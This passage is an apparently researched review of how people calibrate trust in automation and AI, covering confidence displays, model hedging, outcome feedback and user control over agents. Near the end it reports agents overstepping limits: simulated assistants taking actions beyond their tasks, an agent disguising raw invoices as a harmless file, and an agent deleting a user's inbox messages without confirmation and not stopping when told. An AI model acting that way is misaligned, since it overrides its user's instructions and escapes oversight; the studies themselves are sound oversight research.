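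The improvement depends on the user having a better way to settle the doubtful answers, such as their own knowledge or another source. Questions that are hard for the aid may also be hard for people. If the user is right on only half of the "unsure" cases, the total falls to 240, no better than accepting every answer.

### Pilots and drivers

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on experts. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

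Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the benefit came from the updates, not just from learning that the aid was fallible. The better estimates are evidence of calibration. The stalls and reversals suggest pilots also made better decisions case by case, although neither measure separates accepting good advice from rejecting bad advice.

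*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* reports a similar test in a driving simulator. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain and others did not. All of them drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before the car would have hit something. They also knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet trusted it more. That may be reasonable, because the early warning made the car more useful.

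A display can also show several degrees of uncertainty. In *Automation Transparency*, another simulator study, drivers adjusted their behaviour to the level of uncertainty shown. Helldin and colleagues used a display of seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when required, but also spent longer on other activities, so the bars probably did more than make them cautious.

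### What a language model's text leaves out

Researchers can calculate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence the text leaves out. They showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

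Discrimination was measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while readers' confidence scored only 59% to 60%. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

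In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this discrimination with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase about confidence, a difference the researchers treat as no real change.

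Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates a model with reliable hedges, since participants also saw many hedges that did not match. People might learn to use hedges better if a model's hedges were consistently informative.

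Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing what to choose instead.

### Whether models hedge reliably

In those experiments, the researchers decided how confident each answer should sound. Expressed confidence is less dependable when models set it themselves. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

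A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual way and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question repeatedly, treated it as confident if its answers rarely contradicted each other, and then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge.

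For GPT-5, the averages from one set of questions predicted its confidence on similar questions with an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. On different kinds of questions, the error rose to 0.26. A user who learned what "likely" meant in one subject could therefore misread it in another.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers. When Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged answers, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges may therefore be more informative than whether it says "probably" or "perhaps". A model can also be confident in this sense and still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

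### How people respond to hedges

A model's wording strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers to trivia questions 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Near-synonyms could also differ widely, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". But most of the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

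Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, compared two kinds of hedge in an experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional search engine, which answered four of the questions correctly. Some of its answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for another (such as "It's not clear, but"). The researchers hedged both correct and incorrect answers, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

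Even so, people who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly different from the result with no hedges. The table gives the shares of answers people accepted and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
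|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people more cautious about that answer but no better at judging it, as one would expect when hedges are unrelated to correctness. More surprisingly, the first-person group had a higher d′ than the group without hedges, even on unhedged answers. Perhaps the hedges reminded people that the search engine could be wrong and prompted them to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. However, these comparisons of right and wrong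 answers were exploratory, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much people checked.

Hedging also had drawbacks. People accepted 95% of the right answers without an impersonal hedge but only 83% of those with one. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the search engine in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). People without AI help got 74.2% of the questions right, slightly more than any group that had it, because the search engine was wrong half the time. If the search engine had been nearly always right, the same caution could easily have lowered accuracy.

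### How finely to show uncertainty

A single confidence score for a long answer can hide one doubtful claim among several sound ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail in displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Four groups saw the same answers. One group also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded red. The fourth saw no uncertainty information.

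| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. If most of an answer has no red shading, readers may conclude that most of it is safe. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

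With the diagram of reasoning steps, people clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Their accuracy was about the same with the diagram (64.6%) as without it (65.7%), perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking didn't help much.

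None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and the differences in d′ could be chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays differed in other ways. The word display used the probability of each word, while the other two used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, and each had a different visual design. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same fact differently, so red shading doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim. The researchers deliberately left the estimates uncorrected, as many real systems would, so more accurate estimates might have worked better.

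### Percentages that people misread or ignore

People can act on a confidence percentage only if they know what it refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight users of AI chatbots what a confidence score meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified"). Someone who reads "85% confident" this way has little reason to check the answer, but someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error might check it.

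Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but percentages received the lowest trust ratings in the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence indicator, such as 85% or 30%, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

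The indicators had little effect. People rated answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Each person judged only one answer and so couldn't compare it with others or learn whether the indicator was reliable, which means a display might matter more in regular use. In a separate survey of 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly, one of the least common ways of checking an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

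### Confidence that is too high or too low

An inaccurate confidence display can harm people who follow it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed.

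| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 percentage points |

An error of ten percentage points in the stated confidence removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Only 26% of people who saw inflated figures recognised them as too high, and only 29% of those who saw understated figures recognised them as too low.

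In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and let them see during practice which answers were right. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They followed less bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, and their final results did not significantly improve. They lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its stated confidence, although the predictions were still right 70% of the time. Ideally, they would have kept using the AI and subtracted about ten points from its stated confidence.

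Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence, because people in their experiment lost the most trust when an answer shown with high confidence turned out to be wrong. That may protect a chatbot's reputation, but the photograph experiment provides no evidence that it would improve users' decisions, because understating the AI's confidence reduced the benefit of its advice about as much as overstating it did.

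## Feedback on faults and results

A confidence display appears before anyone knows whether an output is right. Users can also learn about a system from state feedback, which shows whether it is working and which mode it is in, and from outcome feedback, which shows whether its output was correct. A ship's navigation display gives state feedback if it shows that it has lost the satellite signal. The crew get outcome feedback when they look for a buoy and see whether it is where the display shows it.

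### The Royal Majesty

The best-known failure of state feedback is the grounding of the Royal Majesty in June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the cable to the satellite antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The satellite receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. By the NTSB's count, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See give. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

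The receiver changed mode, although *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* attributes the change to the autopilot. The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total, showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its own screen, and marked its output data as invalid. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, the installer had not connected its external alarm, and the autopilot could not detect the change because its software did not check whether the data was marked invalid. The main display therefore switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change.

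The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before, so explaining the symbols would not have helped much. Every hour they plotted the ship's coordinates from the receiver's screen on a paper chart, apparently without noticing the letters. Because the plots used the same faulty data as the automation, they only appeared to check it.

### Silence as evidence

The officers had some reason to assume that no alarm meant no problem. Earlier problems with the satellite signal had usually set off a loud alarm and made the electronic map jump about. The alarm sounded when the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate were more than 200 metres apart, which caught erratic satellite data. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both devices were working from the same speed and compass readings, so their positions agreed almost perfectly even though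 both were wrong.

If a fault is present in 1% of hours, and an alarm detects 95% of faults with no false alarms, an hour of silence lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.05%. If the alarm can't detect a particular kind of fault, silence leaves the probability of that fault almost unchanged. The operator can therefore interpret silence only by knowing which faults the alarm covers.

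The crew also had outcome feedback but misread it. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy whose position matched the display by coincidence. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action.

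The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act. It concluded that a continuous alarm would have alerted the crew soon after they left port. That seems likely, since a lost signal is easier to understand than an unexpected light. But the officers had explained away a missing buoy, and they might have done the same with some alarms.

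### How people learn reliability from results

Outcome feedback lets users replace their expectations of a system with its actual record. Suppose a user expects a share p of outputs to be right, and gives this expectation as much weight as S earlier cases. After c correct outputs and f wrong ones, a standard rule for revising the estimate is:

expected reliability = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

When someone starts with high expectations of a system, an error should change those expectations more than a success does. For example, someone who expects 80% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed cases should expect 86% after four correct outputs, but 57% after four wrong ones.

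People may react more strongly than this rule recommends. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

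Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite this work as showing that feedback about a system's limits and errors lets people calibrate their trust more appropriately. This holds for people with a reliable aid, who would otherwise have rejected good advice. With a poor aid, the same explanation may lead people to excuse too many errors, as it might have with the drivers warned about glare.

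### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests what happens when outcome feedback is missing. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. For the first four questions, the assigned answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong. On the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

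The table shows how often participants' final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments.

| Experiment | People | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
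| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser far more than the always-wrong one (p = 0.005 in experiment 1 and p < 0.001 in experiment 3). Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed, but the pattern held in experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random. Some of experiment 3's 420 participants received one-line hints instead of a conversation. The hints were less persuasive, but again the source's record mattered only with feedback. With feedback, an always-right source of hints persuaded 25% of participants and an always-wrong one 6%, compared with 19% and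 16% without it.

The percentages in experiment 3 are lower because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas in experiments 1 and 2 it was one they were unsure about. After seeing the adviser fail four times in a row, 61% of the unsure participants still accepted its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

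People seemed to start with high trust and lose it when they saw errors. In experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had a track record. After four correct answers, it won 90%, which was not a significant increase.

### A good record and a wrong answer

Outcome feedback helped participants tell good advisers from bad ones, but it did not protect them from a good adviser's mistakes. In experiment 3, the adviser's final answer was always wrong. Participants who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had received no feedback on the same adviser. Trusting the adviser more after four successes was reasonable, but it made the adviser's first error more damaging.

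Experiment 1 gives a rough measure of how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, because the final answer was right for about half the participants. They accepted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones (d′ of about −0.2), a difference that could be due to chance. In experiment 4, where participants had been confident of their own answers, they accepted 78% of GPT-5's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.4). Their prior knowledge of the question probably helped them more than the adviser's history did.

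### What people learn from without correct answers

A user who never sees the correct answer can still judge a system by whether it agrees with them. On two-option questions, if the user is right in a share u of cases, the system is right in a share R, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = u × R + (1 − u) × (1 − R)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% reliable system in 74% of cases and with a 60% reliable one in 56%, so the rate of agreement helps the user judge reliability. A user who is right half the time will agree with both systems in 50% of cases and can't use agreement to distinguish them.

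The researchers designed the adviser experiments to remove this clue. Participants had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on half. People who know more about a subject might therefore calibrate their trust better without feedback than these participants did. The researchers cite older studies in which people learned how good human advisers were without seeing correct answers. In one, the advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and a guess that is centuries off is easier to recognize as bad advice than a wrong choice between two options.

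Participants without feedback did resist some of the bad advice. On the first four questions of experiment 3, they sided with the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet participants who had rejected its wrong answers did not become more wary of it. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

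These advisers were unusual because the researchers had instructed the AI models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts. An assistant that makes honest mistakes might defend them less skilfully. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and those who received no feedback were all students.

### Feedback that changes nothing

People can see the correct answer and still not revise their opinion of a system. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI system for 30 tasks each, in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of the 7,200 cases, the rating did not change at all.

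On average, participants revised their ratings about half as much as they should have under the rule for expected reliability (a slope of 0.49, where 1 is ideal). This average combines many ratings that didn't change with a smaller number that changed by roughly the right amount (a slope of 0.95), so it doesn't show that everyone learns too slowly. The higher slope overstates how well participants adjusted, because it leaves out every case in which someone should have changed their rating and didn't.

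Leaving a rating unchanged is sometimes nearly correct. If a user expects 80% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten cases, one success should raise it to only 82%, and few people would adjust a slider for that. One failure should lower it to 73%. Participants changed their ratings more often after surprising results. But those who never changed a rating had seen results that were, on average, just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates stayed about 30 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy, while the average error of the others fell from 31 points to 21.

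Biswas and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which people's beliefs change but their reliance doesn't. They did not test how often the second problem occurs, but experiment 1 on AI advisers offers an example. Participants rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, yet most had just accepted its final answer. A running total of the system's right and wrong answers might help people whose beliefs haven't changed, but people who already distrust the system need another way to find the answer.

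### Results that come late or never

In everyday use, people often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, and many never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear, and that some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

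People may not be able to tell from a result who was responsible for it. For example, a job application can fail despite good advice. In the experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 157 people received help planning their university courses from a human adviser, who in most cases was supported by an AI system. Every final schedule was correct. When the human adviser made a mistake along the way, participants trusted the adviser less, but seeing the AI correct the mistake did not make them trust the AI more.

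Feedback can also be one-sided. An employer who follows an AI system's advice to reject an applicant doesn't find out how well that person would have done. The employer therefore discovers the system's mistakes only when it recommends someone who turns out to do the job badly.

Users take a long time to learn about rare errors, even with immediate and complete feedback. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors in its first 20 outputs, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance. A user who has seen 20 correct outputs in a row therefore can't be sure which system they have.

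This limits what some of the more encouraging experiments on other features can show. Participants who learned to hear doubt in the periscope adviser's voice, or to use the fuller displays for uncrewed vehicles, saw the correct answer after every trial. People who rarely see correct answers may learn which cues to trust much more slowly, or not at all.

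## Giving users control over the system

Users who discover that a system is wrong can act on that only if they have some control over it. Designers can offer four kinds of control. Users can choose when to use the automation, as drivers do when they switch cruise control on or off. They can set its level, which is how much of the task it does by itself. They can edit its output, for example by adjusting a forecast. They can also approve its steps, for example by confirming a purchase before a shopping assistant makes it.

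A product can offer one kind of control without the others. An employee whose company requires a scheduling program can't choose whether to use it, but may be free to change every rota it produces.

### Levels of automation

The table shows five levels of automation for an assistant that books flights.

| Level | What the assistant does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Lists flights and prices | Chooses and books |
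| Advises | Recommends one flight | Decides and books |
| Acts with approval | Prepares the booking and waits | Approves or refuses |
| Acts unless stopped | Books in ten minutes | Cancels in time, if necessary |
| Acts alone | Books at once | Undoes the booking, if possible |

If the user is asleep, an assistant that needs approval won't book anything, while one that acts unless stopped may book the wrong flight. The user's level of control can also differ between parts of a job. For example, the assistant might search by itself but ask before paying.

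Verberne, Ham and Midden, in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, asked 61 people to judge descriptions of three cruise control systems. The first only told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate. The second braked and accelerated itself and told the driver, and the third did so without telling the driver. People rated the systems' trustworthiness at 4.78, 4.10 and 3.65 out of 7, respectively.

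The first two systems both inform the driver, so the drop of 0.68 between them reflects the loss of control. The further drop of 0.45 reflects the loss of information. But people did not find the system that only informed them significantly more acceptable than the one that also took over. They may have trusted the information-only system more because it never brakes and so can do little harm. Nobody drove with any of the systems or knew how often each was right, so the ratings can't show whether control improves calibration.

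### Why control might raise trust

The most obvious reason to trust a system more when it gives users control is that they can correct its mistakes. Suppose a system is right in a share R of cases. Its user fixes a share k of the wrong outputs and spoils a share m of the right ones. Then:

final accuracy = R × (1 − m) + (1 − R) × k

The more reliable a system is, the harder it is for users to improve its accuracy by editing its outputs. Editing improves accuracy only if users fix more outputs than they spoil. If the system is right 60% of the time, users must fix wrong outputs at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they must fix them at more than nine times that rate, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one.

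Control may also lower perceived risk. A user who can stop a payment has less to fear from an assistant that sometimes chooses the wrong account, even if it makes that mistake just as often.

Finally, people may feel that a result is partly their own once they have helped produce it, whether or not they corrected anything. The experiment in which people redrew boxes on images, without affecting the system's outputs, showed that the chance to make corrections can alone change trust. However, those participants believed they were teaching the system, so they may have expected it to improve.

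### Forecasts that people could adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

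In the first experiment, which had 288 participants, only 32% of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. All three groups could choose whether to use the model, so having that choice was not enough by itself to persuade most people to use it.

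The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the allowed adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust it by 2 points as when they could adjust it by 10. Even perfect 2-point adjustments could not have brought its average error below 15.5 points. The ability to correct errors therefore explains little of the effect of giving people control, which fits better with a wish to have some say in the result. People may also not have realized how little a 2-point adjustment could achieve.

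In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts because more of them used it, not because of their adjustments. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust it freely.

Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who relied only on themselves were off by 24.5 points on average, and those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.3. Average error was 18.2 points for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 points, a difference that was not significant. Because participants chose their own method, the groups may have differed in other ways, but limiting adjustments seems to have prevented most of the error that free adjustment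 added.

Control was still worth offering, because the model was more accurate than the people and many would otherwise have rejected it. But every participant had a model of the same quality, so the experiments didn't test whether people would have been more careful with a worse one. The option to adjust also raised the share of people who chose to use forecasts from another person with the same average error, from 21% to 41%. It therefore seems to make people more willing to accept advice in general.

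### Taking part in an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of actions, such as searching for a flight and then booking it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of control over such an agent with 248 people. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started. Some could check each step as it worked and approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. Others could do both or neither. The agent performed six everyday tasks in a simulation.

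The table shows how often the final result was correct, for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Editing the plan | Checking the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

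In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one of them. A few people noticed and split the step. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing tended to make it worse. In the trip-planning task, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and people could catch this error only while checking the agent's steps. Each kind of control therefore helped only when an error occurred at the stage it covered and the user recognised it.

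He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan and each result. People with no control trusted about 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones (a d′ of almost zero). Trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, whether or not people could edit it. Trust matched the quality of the result 64% to 66% of the time in all four groups, excluding tasks in which editing had spoiled the plan.

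The figures for plans are a rough guide, because a plan's quality did not always determine the result. The plan for paying a credit card bill counted as flawed, but the agent working alone still succeeded 78% of the time. The plan for the trip counted as perfect but nearly always led to a wrong result. The figures for trust in results avoid this problem, and they also show no benefit from control.

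Giving users control over the agent did not significantly raise their overall trust in it. Users who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who checked steps were less confident in how the agent carried them out. Both editing and checking made the work more demanding. Users also trusted plans less for tasks they considered riskier (a correlation of −0.29).

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models current agents use. With a better agent, users would have fewer errors to fix and would be more likely to make a good plan worse by changing it.

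### Approving an agent's actions

Approval steps leave the work to the agent but let the user block an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

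One group of users had to decide whether to allow each action. They allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the excessive ones (d′ of about 1.8, c of about −0.7), so they could tell the two apart fairly well but leaned towards approval. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions itself and referred the rest, including all the excessive ones, to the user. This group allowed 46% of the excessive actions.

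A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group still let through 60% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time.

It is unclear why they approved so many. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see requests in that category, so those who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. Excessive actions also aren't necessarily unwanted. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the help. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how many excessive actions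 people blocked.

The information shown in a request makes a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv", which looks harmless, but it has copied the raw invoices into that file. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

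| What the request showed | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | −0.76 |
| Exact action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Action, user's instructions and full history | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People with the fullest display were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also more cautious. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step connected the same facts into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". This may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance.

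People would probably catch fewer unsafe requests in real use than in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe and gave them a reason to stay alert. The consequence statements in the experiment were also correct, whereas an automatic monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested separately missed about 11% of violations.

### Recognising errors in time

Even complete control over a system does little for users who can't see what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent and could edit its code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They fixed only 28 of 71 errors that the built-in checks didn't catch. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and they were almost as confident as when they had fixed the error.

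Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The share of errors fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that users fixed 39% of errors overall. At that rate, editing the work of an agent that is right 90% of the time improves accuracy only if the user spoils fewer than about 4% of its correct outputs.

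*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a technology company could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, yet 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. In a later experiment with 12 other people, a redesigned display of the agent's work barely changed how accurately they judged its answers (77% compared with 73%). But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

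Users can also stop exercising the control they have. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people who steered an agent's plan often checked intermediate results early in the session but checked less as they grew tired and hurried to finish. Meanwhile, their reported trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, although the first figure was for language models in general. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is dangerous because an agent with a sound plan can still take unsound actions, as the trip-planning agent did.

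A user who recognises an error also needs time to stop it. In the currency task, people who noticed the missing transaction only after the agent had started could no longer add a step to the plan. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her and did not stop when she told it to.

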